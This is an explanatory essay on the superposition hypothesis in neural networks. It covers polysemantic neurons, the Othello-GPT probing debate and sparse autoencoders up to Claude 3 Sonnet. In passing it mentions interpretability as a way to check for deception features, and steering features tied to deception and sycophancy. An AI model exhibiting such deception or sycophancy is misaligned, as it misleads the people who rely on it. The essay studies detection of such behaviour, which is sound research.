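A neuron can respond to several features even if the layer has plenty of room for all of them. Suppose two neurons both rest at a value of 1. Feature 1 pushes both up equally, along the direction (0.71, 0.71), and feature 2 pushes the first up and the second down, along (0.71, −0.71). At strength 0.8, feature 1 moves the neurons to 1.57 and 1.57, and feature 2 moves them to 1.57 and 0.43. The first neuron has the same value in both cases, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic.

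Yet there is no superposition here, because the two directions are perpendicular. Once the resting values are subtracted, the sum of the two neurons times 0.71 is exactly the strength of feature 1, and their difference times 0.71 is the strength of feature 2. This works even when both features are present, which is when superposition causes errors. In a 2022 passage comparing their ideas with neuroscience, Elhage and colleagues note that every neuron could be extremely polysemantic in a code with no more features than dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, makes the same point about features that are combinations of neurons. The weakness of this account is that it needs an explanation for why features don't line up with neurons, since nonlinear layers give them a reason to.

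In *Incidental polysemanticity* (15 November 2023), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues offered a rival account, arguing that some neurons become polysemantic by accident. They studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random initial weights cause some neurons to favour two features at once, and training then strengthens both connections. A penalty that encourages sparse activations can keep both connections in place, as can noise in the neurons.

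Features can end up sharing a neuron even when there are neurons to spare. Suppose each of 100 features starts out leaning towards one random neuron out of 400. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair lands on the same neuron with probability 1/400, so about 12 pairs should overlap. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 5,000 neurons. Some overlaps disappear in training, but Lecomte and colleagues show mathematically that a constant fraction can survive.

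The two accounts can imply different remedies. Elhage and colleagues found that a penalty on hidden activations easily removes superposition from their toy models, but a similar penalty can preserve accidental polysemanticity. Both accounts lead to the major prediction, however. In Lecomte and colleagues' basic setup, no two features ever appear in the same input, so sharing a neuron causes no errors. If features often appeared together, sharing would cause errors, and training would tend to undo it. Accidental polysemanticity should therefore also be more common when features are rare, so a successful test of the major prediction would support both accounts.

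Some of what looks like several meanings in one neuron may also come from which texts the researchers searched. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators looked for a common pattern among the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction. They found one for 80% of the sets from the model's own coordinates and 82% of the sets from random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen groups of sentences. Across four collections of text, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate.

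The table compares the three accounts of how neurons become polysemantic with the four observations. Each entry is a judgement about what the account implies, not a measurement.

| Observation | Superposition | Features at an angle to the neurons | Accidental overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons exist | Expected if features are sparse | Expected | Expected |
| Clean and polysemantic neurons share layers | Expected at intermediate sparsity | Needs some features to line up and others not to | Expected, since only some features collide |
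| InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in later layers | Needs later features to be rarer | Needs later features to line up less well | Needs later layers to be more crowded |
| Early transformer neurons are very polysemantic | Needs early features to be very rare | Needs early features to line up badly | Needs early layers to be very crowded |

None of the observations distinguishes superposition from the other causes of polysemanticity. A network could also have all three kinds of polysemanticity, and *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), the workshop paper that Lecomte and colleagues developed from their post, presents accidental overlap as compatible with the usual account. Shi and colleagues write that the relative contributions of the different causes in a trained model "have not been measured". Showing that more features can be read back from a layer than it has dimensions would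 be stronger evidence for superposition, since a list of polysemantic neurons gives neither the number of features nor the angles between them.

### What the authors expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues had an intuition that superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons would likely generalise to real networks. They thought the link to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, might generalise too. They considered the other results "much more uncertain", especially the geometry (the regular polytopes into which toy features arrange themselves) and the learning dynamics (such as sudden jumps in the toy networks during training).

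This ranking affects how to score the paper. The mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons was a safe claim because people had already seen it in real networks. Nobody can directly observe superposition in real networks without first knowing the features. The link to adversarial examples was a new claim about real networks, and it was qualified with "perhaps". If the polytopes never appear in a language model, that counts only slightly against the theory, and if they do appear, they support it less than they would have after a confident prediction. But the ranking gives no probabilities, and elsewhere the paper says it is "very unclear" what to generalise from the toy models.

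### Two versions of one paper

The web version of the paper is still dated 14 September 2022, but its text has changed since then. A preprint server has a copy of the earlier text. The differences matter for judging what the paper predicted and what it acknowledged as already known.

| Subject | Archived copy, September 2022 | Later web version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier interpretability papers | They had "speculated" about superposition | They had "considered" it |
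| The toy result | A direct demonstration that superposition occurs | Adds that in this case superposition is the "ground truth", and not "just a useful post-hoc interpretation" |
| Origin of the idea | Two origins: polysemantic neurons, and work by Cheung and colleagues on storing several whole models in one set of weights | Arora and colleagues' work on word embeddings is the earliest known reference, with the work on neurons developing in parallel |
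| Sparse coding | One way to find the features, and a massive engineering challenge | Adds a section on the method's history, reports Conjecture's early success on toy data and calls the situation "quite optimistic" |
| Outside comments | Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI | Adds several more, including one on a network trained to play the board game Othello |

The added sentence about post-hoc interpretation is correct for the toy networks, whose features the experimenters chose and whose weights anyone can inspect, but it doesn't extend to language models. A reader who sees the sentence dated 2022 could easily take it as an early answer to the objection that superposition only redescribes what researchers find, but the September text contains no such answer.

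The credit to Arora and colleagues raises the possibility that researchers could have reached superposition from word embeddings alone. Polysemantic neurons would then pass Worrall's test and might support the hypothesis after all. This argument has some force, because Elhage and colleagues note in the web version that Arora and colleagues extended the idea beyond word senses to many sparse "atoms of discourse" in superposition. Even so, polysemantic neurons would be only weak evidence for the hypothesis, since we would also expect them if features lay at an angle to the neurons or overlapped by accident.

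The revisions were made openly. The web version has a section on connections that readers pointed out after publication, and its acknowledgements thank two people for related work that Elhage and colleagues had originally missed. But Conjecture did not report its autoencoder results until late 2022, so a reader who relied on the printed date would think the September paper already included the finding that sparse autoencoders work on toy data. Only the archived copy shows what Elhage and colleagues had committed to before those results.

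## The Othello board, predicted against the evidence

The toy model assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction. If real networks represented features in some other way, the mathematics of overlapping directions wouldn't apply to them. In October 2022, a month after Elhage and colleagues published the toy model, a study seemed to have found such a network, trained on the board game Othello. By the following March, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had shown that the network used directions after all. He described the outcome as a successful prediction for the linear representation hypothesis.

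### A board that linear probes could not read

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so working out the current position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer with eight layers and 512 dimensions on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network saw only lists of tile names, such as E3, and learned to predict the next one. Its top guess was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's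 error rate was 0.02%.

They then tested whether the activations encoded the state of the board. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, in this case whether a given tile is black, white or empty. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, so it should succeed if the property corresponds to a direction. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer and can combine directions in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the network's eight layers.

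| Probe | Network with random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |

Training the network greatly improved the nonlinear probes but barely improved the linear ones. But a nonlinear probe can do some of the calculation itself, so its success doesn't prove that the network uses the board. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues chose one tile to change and adjusted the activations by gradient descent, x′ = x − α·∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α is the step size. They repeated the edit after every later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board.

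The network then chose moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have reached it. The edits cut the average number of wrong moves from 2.68 to 0.12, according to *Seven Mental*, a set of online paper summaries and so a weaker source than the papers themselves. The network therefore seemed to compute the board, use it, and store it in a form that no set of directions could capture.

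### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, solved the puzzle over a weekend. He noticed that some neurons fired on every other move. On odd-numbered moves, one neuron in the fifth layer seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2, and on even-numbered moves it seemed to detect the reverse colours. He concluded that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white.

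A short calculation shows why this made the linear probes fail. For one occupied tile, let u be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when u and p are equal. A linear probe calculates au + bp + c, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The probe's outputs for the two black cases (u and p both +1, or both −1) sum to 2c, and so do its outputs for the two white cases. No linear probe can classify all four cases correctly, because 2c would have to be both positive and negative. A nonlinear probe can, since ReLU(u + p) + ReLU(−u − p) is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one.

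The original error rate fits this explanation. Roughly half the tiles are empty on average, so a probe that correctly identified every occupied tile but assigned their colours at random would be wrong on about a quarter of the tiles. Li and colleagues' linear probes did only slightly better.

Nanda trained separate linear probes on black's turns and white's turns, and each was nearly perfect. His task was somewhat easier than the original, because he left out the first and last five moves of each game. He then edited the network's representation of the board with much simpler arithmetic. If d is a direction of length 1 that separates "mine" from "theirs" on some tile, the edit to an activation x is x′ = x − (1 + s)(x·d)d. With s = 1, this reverses the activation's coordinate along d and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. The network usually switched to moves that were legal on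 the edited board. But Nanda tried only a handful of positions, had to vary s between 0 and 16 to get good results, and called this the weakest part of his work.

In a more thorough follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) confirmed the linear representation and controlled the network's moves by adding vectors. *Seven Mental* reports an accuracy of about 99% for their linear probes and an average error of 0.10 after their edits, against 0.12 for the gradient method. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found linearly encoded boards even in a network with one layer and one attention head. Its edits showed that networks used this information only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

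### Was it a prediction?

Nanda's claim is based on a conversation between Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both the Othello study and the toy-model paper. In his post, Nanda writes that he "gathers" Olah pre-registered the prediction that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was genuinely nonlinear. In a comment published with the toy-model paper, Nanda calls this an "informal pre-registered prediction" that went against the evidence at the time.

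Pre-registration normally means depositing a dated statement of what you expect before running the study, and nobody appears to have published one here. Both accounts of the conversation come from Nanda, who heard about it afterwards, and neither includes its date. The date on the toy-model paper doesn't help date the conversation, because his comment is a later addition to the web version.

There is still good reason to believe the conversation took place and went roughly as Nanda describes. Olah and Wattenberg both commented on his work before he published the post, so they could have corrected him. Wattenberg, who had taken the other side, then co-authored the follow-up paper. The general hypothesis was on record in *Zoom In*.

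| Claim | Earliest public record | On record before the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Networks represent features as directions | *Zoom In*, March 2020 | Yes |
| Othello-GPT stores the board linearly, using some other set of features | Nanda's post, March 2023 | No, though Olah probably said it beforehand |
| Those features are "mine" and "theirs" | Nanda's post | No |
| Editing along those directions changes the moves | Nanda's post | No |

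All four claims date from well before Anthropic published its results for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024.

The prediction was also less specific than the result. According to Nanda, Olah expected some linear representation to underlie the nonlinear one but didn't say which features it would use. Nanda found those by examining neurons, and he looked partly because he already believed in linear representations. The hypothesis gave researchers a reason to look for better features, which was a real contribution but a smaller one than predicting the features themselves.

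### Does changing the features save the hypothesis too easily?

Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what you consider to be the features. Without some limit on that choice, the hypothesis would be empty, because a defender could choose new features after every failed test. For example, we could call each of the 512 numbers in the activation a feature, and every network would then have a linear representation.

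Nanda's change was much more constrained than that. He used one rule for the whole board, swapping the labels whenever white is about to move. The rule also makes sense in the game, because changing the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's. A network that plays both sides can therefore use the same calculation for both. Nanda later learned that Haoxing Du had made the same observation in networks that play Go.

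The new coding also had implications that could have proved false. If "mine" and "theirs" are the real features, a probe trained only on black's turns should work on white's turns once we swap its labels. It did, though less accurately in the corners. A probe trained after the sixth layer also worked after the fourth. Editing along a single direction should also change which moves the network predicts as legal. This would not be guaranteed if the code merely happened to suit the probe. The repair was progressive by Lakatos's conditions, because it implied new facts and Nanda confirmed some of them.

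Nanda goes too far when he says the linear representation hypothesis "faced genuine risk of falsification". Olah's reported claim was that some suitable set of features exists, and a failure to find one cannot refute that claim. If "mine" and "theirs" had failed, somebody could have suggested another coding. The hypothesis did risk a loss of confidence. If Nanda and others had searched for a linear code without success, it would have become hard to avoid concluding that the code was nonlinear, which Nanda thought would be a serious setback for the whole effort to reverse-engineer networks.

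The result also distinguished between two views that people actually held. On Wattenberg's view, a simple recoding should not have made linear probes work. The result therefore carries more weight than the existence of polysemantic neurons, which superposition and its rivals all led us to expect.

Others soon treated the matter as settled. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues called the original study an "apparent counterexample" that Nanda had resolved. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) lists game state alongside sentiment as a feature that linear probes can read. Neither citation adds new evidence about Othello.

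### Room to spare

Even a perfect result in Othello would have provided little evidence about superposition. The board has 64 squares, and Nanda's coding uses two directions for each, one for "mine" against "theirs" and one for empty against occupied. These 128 directions could all be perpendicular in the network's 512-dimensional space, leaving three-quarters of it for other information.

Elhage and colleagues treat linearity and superposition as separate properties. They expected linear representations to be widespread but superposition to occur only in some cases. Superposition requires linear representations, but a network can have them without superposition. If the Othello board representation had still appeared nonlinear, it would have cast doubt on the foundations of the toy theory. Finding it linear removed that doubt but gave no evidence about whether the network has more features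 than dimensions. Nanda guessed that Othello-GPT probably does use superposition and suggested looking for it in the neurons as a follow-up.

### What counts as linear, and the onion networks

The definition of linearity changed in 2024. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) had reported features that form circles, which no single direction can represent. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah conceded that the 2022 definition had combined two claims, that each feature has a single dimension and that features are linear in the mathematical sense. He kept only the second, which means that the network combines features by adding their vectors and that a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer.

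Olah argued that the Othello result still supports the narrower hypothesis, because linear probes and edits test whether features add and scale, not whether they have one dimension. This is reasonable, but it means the hypothesis lost some of its content after contrary evidence appeared. Olah did say what would count against the remainder, writing that it is "back to the drawing board" if representations turn out not to add and scale in this way.

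A counterexample of that sort appeared in August 2024. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks stored each token's position in the list by using a different order of magnitude for each position, rather than giving each position its own directions. The researchers called these onion representations, because one has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next.

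Suppose each token is either plus or minus, and the network stores the first as ±1 and the second as ±0.1 in a single number. The total is 1.1 or −0.9 when the second token is plus and 0.9 or −1.1 when it is minus, so no single threshold can read the second token. We have to work out the first token and subtract its value. This encoding breaks Olah's rule about scaling, because shrinking the first token's vector to a tenth of its length gives the vector for the same token in second place, rather than a weaker version of the same feature.

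Changing the features doesn't help with the networks Csordás and colleagues studied in the way it did in Othello. To check their account of how these networks store tokens, they learned a scaling factor for each position and used the factors to read and change the stored tokens. Their result refutes the strong linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features only as directions. A commenter on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* had expected it to be false because people use neural networks to learn functions they couldn't have thought of themselves.

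An appendix to the web version of the toy-model paper contains an example much like the onion. Elhage and colleagues pack two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into one number t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z, where ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down to a whole number. With Z = 10, x = 0.47 and y = 0.8, t is 0.48. The first decimal digit of t gives x rounded down to one decimal place, and the rest gives y exactly. They found that a version of this code that a network could implement beat simple linear compression on dense inputs, but thought models were unlikely to use such schemes widely.

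One family of small recurrent networks can't show that the prediction of linear representations was wrong, especially as the larger networks in the same study did learn linear representations. But large language models could still learn nonlinear "onion" representations, despite having thousands of dimensions. Whether a network learns them probably depends on how much it has to store relative to its size, and if the superposition hypothesis is true, language models are short of space too.

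## Sparse autoencoders and whether interpretable features were predicted

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions in language models that are often easy to understand. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their SAE results had made them more confident that some version of the superposition hypothesis is true. How much these results support the hypothesis depends on what people had predicted in writing beforehand, and on whether someone who had never heard of superposition would have expected the same results.

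### The forecast of September 2022

Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition. Researchers could create models without it, find the directions an ordinary model uses, or change a model just enough to make its directions easier to find. They titled their discussion of the second approach "Finding an overcomplete basis", meaning a set with more directions than the space has dimensions.

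They treated this as a sparse coding problem, in which a table H of activations (d inputs by m neurons) is approximated by a product AB. A is a table of feature strengths (d by n) that are mostly zero, and the n rows of B are the directions. For a large language model, they imagined starting with millions of neurons and billions of tokens and expanding the table a thousand times or more. With a million neurons, a thousandfold expansion would mean a billion directions of a million numbers each. They called this a "massive" sparse coding problem and noted that it differed from the engineering that AI laboratories were set up to do.

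They also expected difficulty because nobody would know how many features to look for, and because decoding would start after training had fixed the model's superposition. They believed that all three approaches could work on their toy models, but that all of them looked "very difficult" for modern large language models. They were more optimistic about removing superposition from real networks during training, which they expected to be possible with some loss of performance. They did not predict whether sparse coding would work on a language model.

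The superposition hypothesis also doesn't imply that people will understand the features. Elhage and colleagues deliberately allowed for features that nobody understands yet. They made a separate assumption, decomposability, that a network's activations break down into independently understandable features, and they expected this to be widespread. If dictionary learning had returned features nobody could interpret, a defender of superposition could have blamed decomposability, the size of the dictionary or the training of the autoencoder. Interpretable features therefore support the two assumptions together, and it takes further evidence to show that superposition explains any part of the result.

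*Toy Models of Superposition* defines a "solution to superposition" as any method that lets researchers list all of a model's features. With a full list, one could hope to show, for example, that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain computations. A method that finds many interpretable features but misses an unknown number of others does not meet this standard.

### Conjecture's artificial features and its language model

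In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture tried an SAE on artificial activations. They drew twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions and added up a few of them to make each data point. Some features appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together.

Because they had chosen the features, they could measure how many the autoencoder found. They matched each true direction with the closest learned direction and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs, so a perfect dictionary scores 1. The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely when its dictionary was one to eight times as large as the true one. The penalty also had to fall within a certain range, but the highest value that worked was almost ten times the lowest.

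The result slightly surprised the Conjecture researchers, who had thought that an autoencoder might reconstruct the activations well using the wrong directions. Other researchers they talked to had also been unsure. They later found that a textbook already contained a proof that L1 minimisation can recover sparse features, and that researchers working on disentangled representations had reported something similar that year. Elhage and colleagues had also said they believed sparse coding could work on toy models. So the success had been predicted, and mathematicians had good reasons to expect it. The experiment only tested the method, because Conjecture had put the features in superposition by hand, so it could not show whether trained networks do this themselves. By June 2023 several people had repeated the experiment, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, according to *[Replication] Conjecture’s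 Sparse Coding in Toy Models*.

One flaw emerged later, in a discussion below Conjecture's post. The L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If the true strength is 2 and the SAE gives x, its loss is (2 − x)² + x, which is lowest at x = 1.5. An SAE can therefore find a feature's exact direction and still underestimate its strength.

Conjecture also tried the method on a six-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. The model's true features were unknown, so they used indirect signs to judge the results. One sign relied on the idea that there are many wrong dictionaries but only one right one, so two dictionaries of different sizes should agree if both have found the true features. On the artificial data, the signs pointed to the correct settings. On the language model, dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features, and the other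 signs were unclear too.

The team suggested that the dictionaries might have been too small, the training too short or the data too noisy, or that the language model might not have had consistent features at all. The last explanation would have counted against the hypothesis, while the others were adjustments to Lakatos's protective belt. Sharkey later suspected that the autoencoders were undertrained. He also regretted a mistake in how the team had scaled the penalty, which made good settings harder to find.

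The Conjecture post contains two forecasts more specific than anything in the toy-model paper. The first, which came closer to what happened, was that it would probably be possible to identify the true features of small language models, "insofar as they exist". The second was a warning that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training them, which would make building models without superposition look more attractive.

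### Small language models in 2023

Huben and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). They measured interpretability automatically. A language model reads samples of text on which a feature is active, writes a description of the feature, and then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

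The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five features in one dictionary, which the team listed without selecting them, scored between −0.11 and 0.57 and averaged about 0.31. One responded to the letter W and words beginning with it, and another to legal terms and court cases.

More importantly, the team also scored the individual coordinates of the activations, random directions, and the directions from principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA looks for perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and ICA looks for directions whose strengths are as statistically independent as possible. Neither returns more directions than there are dimensions, so both serve as controls without superposition. The SAE features scored far higher in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were only about as good as ICA, and in the final layer they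 were hardly better than the alternatives. The team suggested that features in later layers may be harder to describe from the input alone, because their effect on the output explains them best.

They then tested whether the model uses these directions. They took sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives someone a snack, so that the model should continue with "Bob". In a second version, Vanessa took Bob's place. They ran both versions and changed the activations of the original using the formula

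x′ = x + Σⱼ(c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ

where fⱼ is the direction of feature j, cⱼ is its strength in the original run and c̄ⱼ its strength in the Vanessa run. The sum covers only the features that they chose to change. In layer 11 of the larger model, they needed to change fewer SAE features than PCA components to bring the output equally close to the Vanessa version, and the changes to the activations were smaller. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. But the autoencoders with the strongest penalties reconstructed the activations less well, so even changing many features left the output further from the target.

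Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic chose a smaller model so that they could examine its features more closely. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They had first tried stronger dictionary-learning methods but had problems with overfitting. They also worried that a very powerful method could recover features that the transformer itself can't read. An SAE is about as simple as one of the transformer's own layers, which makes this less likely.

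Most of the analysis used a dictionary with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. One author rated 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, covering the whole range of activation strengths. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median sample from a feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't even guess what it represented. In an automated test, Claude used descriptions of the features and neurons to predict which next words each one makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

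One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is active above a certain strength. The neuron that most resembles it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. This fits the toy theory well, because languages seldom appear together and so cause little interference when they share a neuron. However, accidental overlap would also produce such mixtures.

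I find the features' effects on the model's output the strongest evidence. The SAE is trained only on activations, with no information about how the transformer uses them. Even so, the Arabic feature mainly raises the probability of Arabic tokens, and removing it makes the model worse at predicting them. In the terms used earlier, this result is use-novel, because nobody used the output to find the feature. It shows that at least some features play a part in the model's computation and aren't just patterns in the text. However, the test was unusually easy because features in a one-layer transformer affect the output almost linearly.

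Other findings were a surprise. The team found more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing, and wrote that they had not expected such features. They also found one that responds to base64 text (a way of writing data as ordinary characters) only when the data are themselves plain text. Nobody could have deduced these from the toy model. Nanda trained an SAE on a similar transformer and confirmed that many of the SAE's features were interpretable, but more than half were rarely active, and nearly all of those detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

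### Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues were hopeful that SAEs or similar methods would work on the most capable models, and mentioned supporting preliminary results. They estimated that an SAE for a layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 features per neuron, would need about 20 billion parameters. Training it might take more compute than training the original model, a worry Conjecture had already raised.

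Templeton and colleagues reported the result seven months later. They had trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, or fewer than one in 3,000 in the smallest dictionary and one in 110,000 in the largest. The SAEs left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

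About 2% of features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 1, 2.7 and 11.7 million active features, so making the dictionary eight times larger, from 4 to 34 million, yielded only about four times as many active features. Anthropic didn't publish the width of the model, so outsiders cannot calculate how overcomplete these dictionaries were.

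One feature responds to references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to abstract concepts such as sarcasm and errors in code. Many respond to the same concept in several languages. They also respond to images, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAEs on text alone. Checking a feature's description against images is a much harder test than finding more text that fits it. The toy theory gives no reason to expect the response to images, since it concerns how features share space, not which features a model will learn.

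The team also changed the strength of features and found that the model's behaviour changed accordingly, including for features related to deception, sycophancy and bias. This shows that the directions influence the model, but it isn't evidence for superposition in particular, because people had already steered models with directions found in other ways. The team warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies is different from telling them, and said they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

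### What people had written down before each test

The table compares the four most important claims with the first tests of each. All the recorded forecasts predate the Claude 3 Sonnet results of 21 May 2024.

| Claim | Earliest record | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding can recover features in toy settings | Elhage and colleagues, September 2022, as a belief | Conjecture, December 2022 | Nearly complete recovery of artificial features |
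| Researchers will probably be able to identify the features of small language models | Conjecture, December 2022 | Huben and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Many interpretable features, with no list of true ones to check them against |
| SAEs or similar methods will work on the most capable models | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023, as a hope | Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Millions of features from a medium-sized commercial model, with an incomplete set |
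| Features learned from text will respond to images | None | Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Confirmed for many features |

People already working on SAEs predicted, before the tests, that the method would find interpretable features in large language models, and they became more confident as results came in. Elhage and colleagues' 2022 toy-model paper gave them a reason to try the method but contained no prediction that it would work.

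### Interpretable directions without superposition

The obvious alternative explanation to superposition is that features don't line up with individual neurons but also don't outnumber the dimensions. If so, a method that searches for sparse directions will still find interpretable ones.

Researchers had already found interpretable directions of this kind. Bricken and colleagues cite Arora and colleagues' work on word senses and several other studies that used sparse methods to find structure in word embeddings, including one that used a sparse autoencoder. They also cite Yun and colleagues, who in 2021 applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. That study used fewer directions than the residual stream had dimensions, so its success did not depend on superposition. Anyone who knew this work in 2022 had some reason to expect that dictionary learning would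 find meaningful directions in a larger transformer, whatever they thought of the toy model.

The later studies include similar evidence. Bricken and colleagues could interpret many of the features in their smallest dictionary, which was not overcomplete because it had 512 features for 512 neurons. Two of these features, one for words in capital letters and one for underscores, each make the text that activates the other more likely, and together they produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. ICA matched the SAEs in layer 4 of Huben and colleagues' model without any extra directions.

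A larger dictionary does not settle the question either, because the sparsity penalty can create extra features. Suppose a network has only two features, "the" and "physics", with perpendicular directions of length 1. When the word "the" appears in a physics text, both are active at strength 1. An SAE that describes this activation with those two features has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An SAE with a third feature, halfway between the other two, can describe it with that feature alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. If the dictionary has room and the combination is common enough, training will favour the third feature. The SAE would then have three interpretable features in a two-dimensional space, although the network has only two features and no superposition.

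This supports Barez and colleagues' point that interpretable features do not by themselves establish superposition. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty may push the dictionary too far towards features for specific combinations. They still thought some of these combinations were real, because a network that represents "the" and "physics" separately has to add their effects on the next word, while a separate feature for the combination lets it predict that word more sharply.

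A more specific sign of superposition appears in the small, seemingly random effects that features have on unrelated words. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point and found a matching Arabic feature in it. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91 over 40 million tokens, but their effects on the output had a correlation of only 0.23. Both strongly favoured Arabic tokens, while their weak effects on thousands of other tokens looked like noise. We would expect this if each network packed its features together in its own way, with some unavoidable interference.

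But the team also pointed out that training may not push a network to remove small effects on words to which it already assigns very low probability. Those effects would then remain even if the network had plenty of room. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would need to vary the amount of room in the network and check whether the noise changes as the theory implies.

### Untrained networks

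SAE features might also reflect the text more than the network. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer, which kept the same weight values but destroyed what the network had learned. An SAE trained on the shuffled network found many features for single tokens, such as "file" or "nature", and others that responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts. They couldn't make sense of most features that responded to more than a single token, and concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

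*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that standard measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. This may be compatible with the finding of Bricken and colleagues, because they inspected the features by hand. A feature that responds to a single token is easy to describe, and its activations are easy to predict from the description, so an automated procedure could give it a high score even though it shows nothing that the network has learned.

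An untrained transformer can have a kind of superposition. It gives each token in its vocabulary a random vector, and a vocabulary usually has far more tokens than the network has dimensions. The vectors are almost perpendicular, and only a few tokens affect any one activation. This is close to Conjecture's artificial data, so we should expect an SAE to recover some of the tokens. But the toy theory is that training puts features in superposition because doing so reduces the loss. A good score on a trained network doesn't support that claim if an untrained network gets a similar score.

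The results for random networks weaken the evidence from automated scores the most, including Huben and colleagues' comparison with neurons. They weaken the evidence from the features' effects much less. An untrained network has learned nothing about which words follow Arabic text, so there is no reason to expect a feature that responds to Arabic in such a network to make Arabic words more likely.

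### Othello and the comparison with linear probes

A linear probe is a natural alternative to an SAE, since it also finds a direction and is much simpler to train. But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what researchers already know to look for, while an SAE can reveal unexpected features, such as the base64 feature, without labels. If an SAE recovers what the network represents, it should also find the features that a probe finds with labels.

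Othello-GPT is such a case. Linear probes can read nearly every tile of the board from the network when the tiles are labeled "mine" and "theirs", but according to the title of a March 2024 research report, SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features.

Supporters of SAEs can reasonably reply that the board features are not sparse. On average, about half the tiles are empty, so the feature for an empty tile is active about half the time, and "mine" and "theirs" are each active about a quarter of the time. The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using features that are active so often. Failing to find them doesn't contradict the superposition hypothesis, which leads us to look for rare features in crowded networks. But if networks also rely on common features, an SAE will miss some of what they represent, and a list of its features cannot be the complete list that Elhage and colleagues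 wanted.

### The method in 2026

Researchers still use SAEs widely enough that Barez and colleagues devote a long part of their 2026 survey to them and their variants. They date the extraction of features from models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. They also cover newer related methods, including transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations, and crosscoders, which are used to find features shared between layers.

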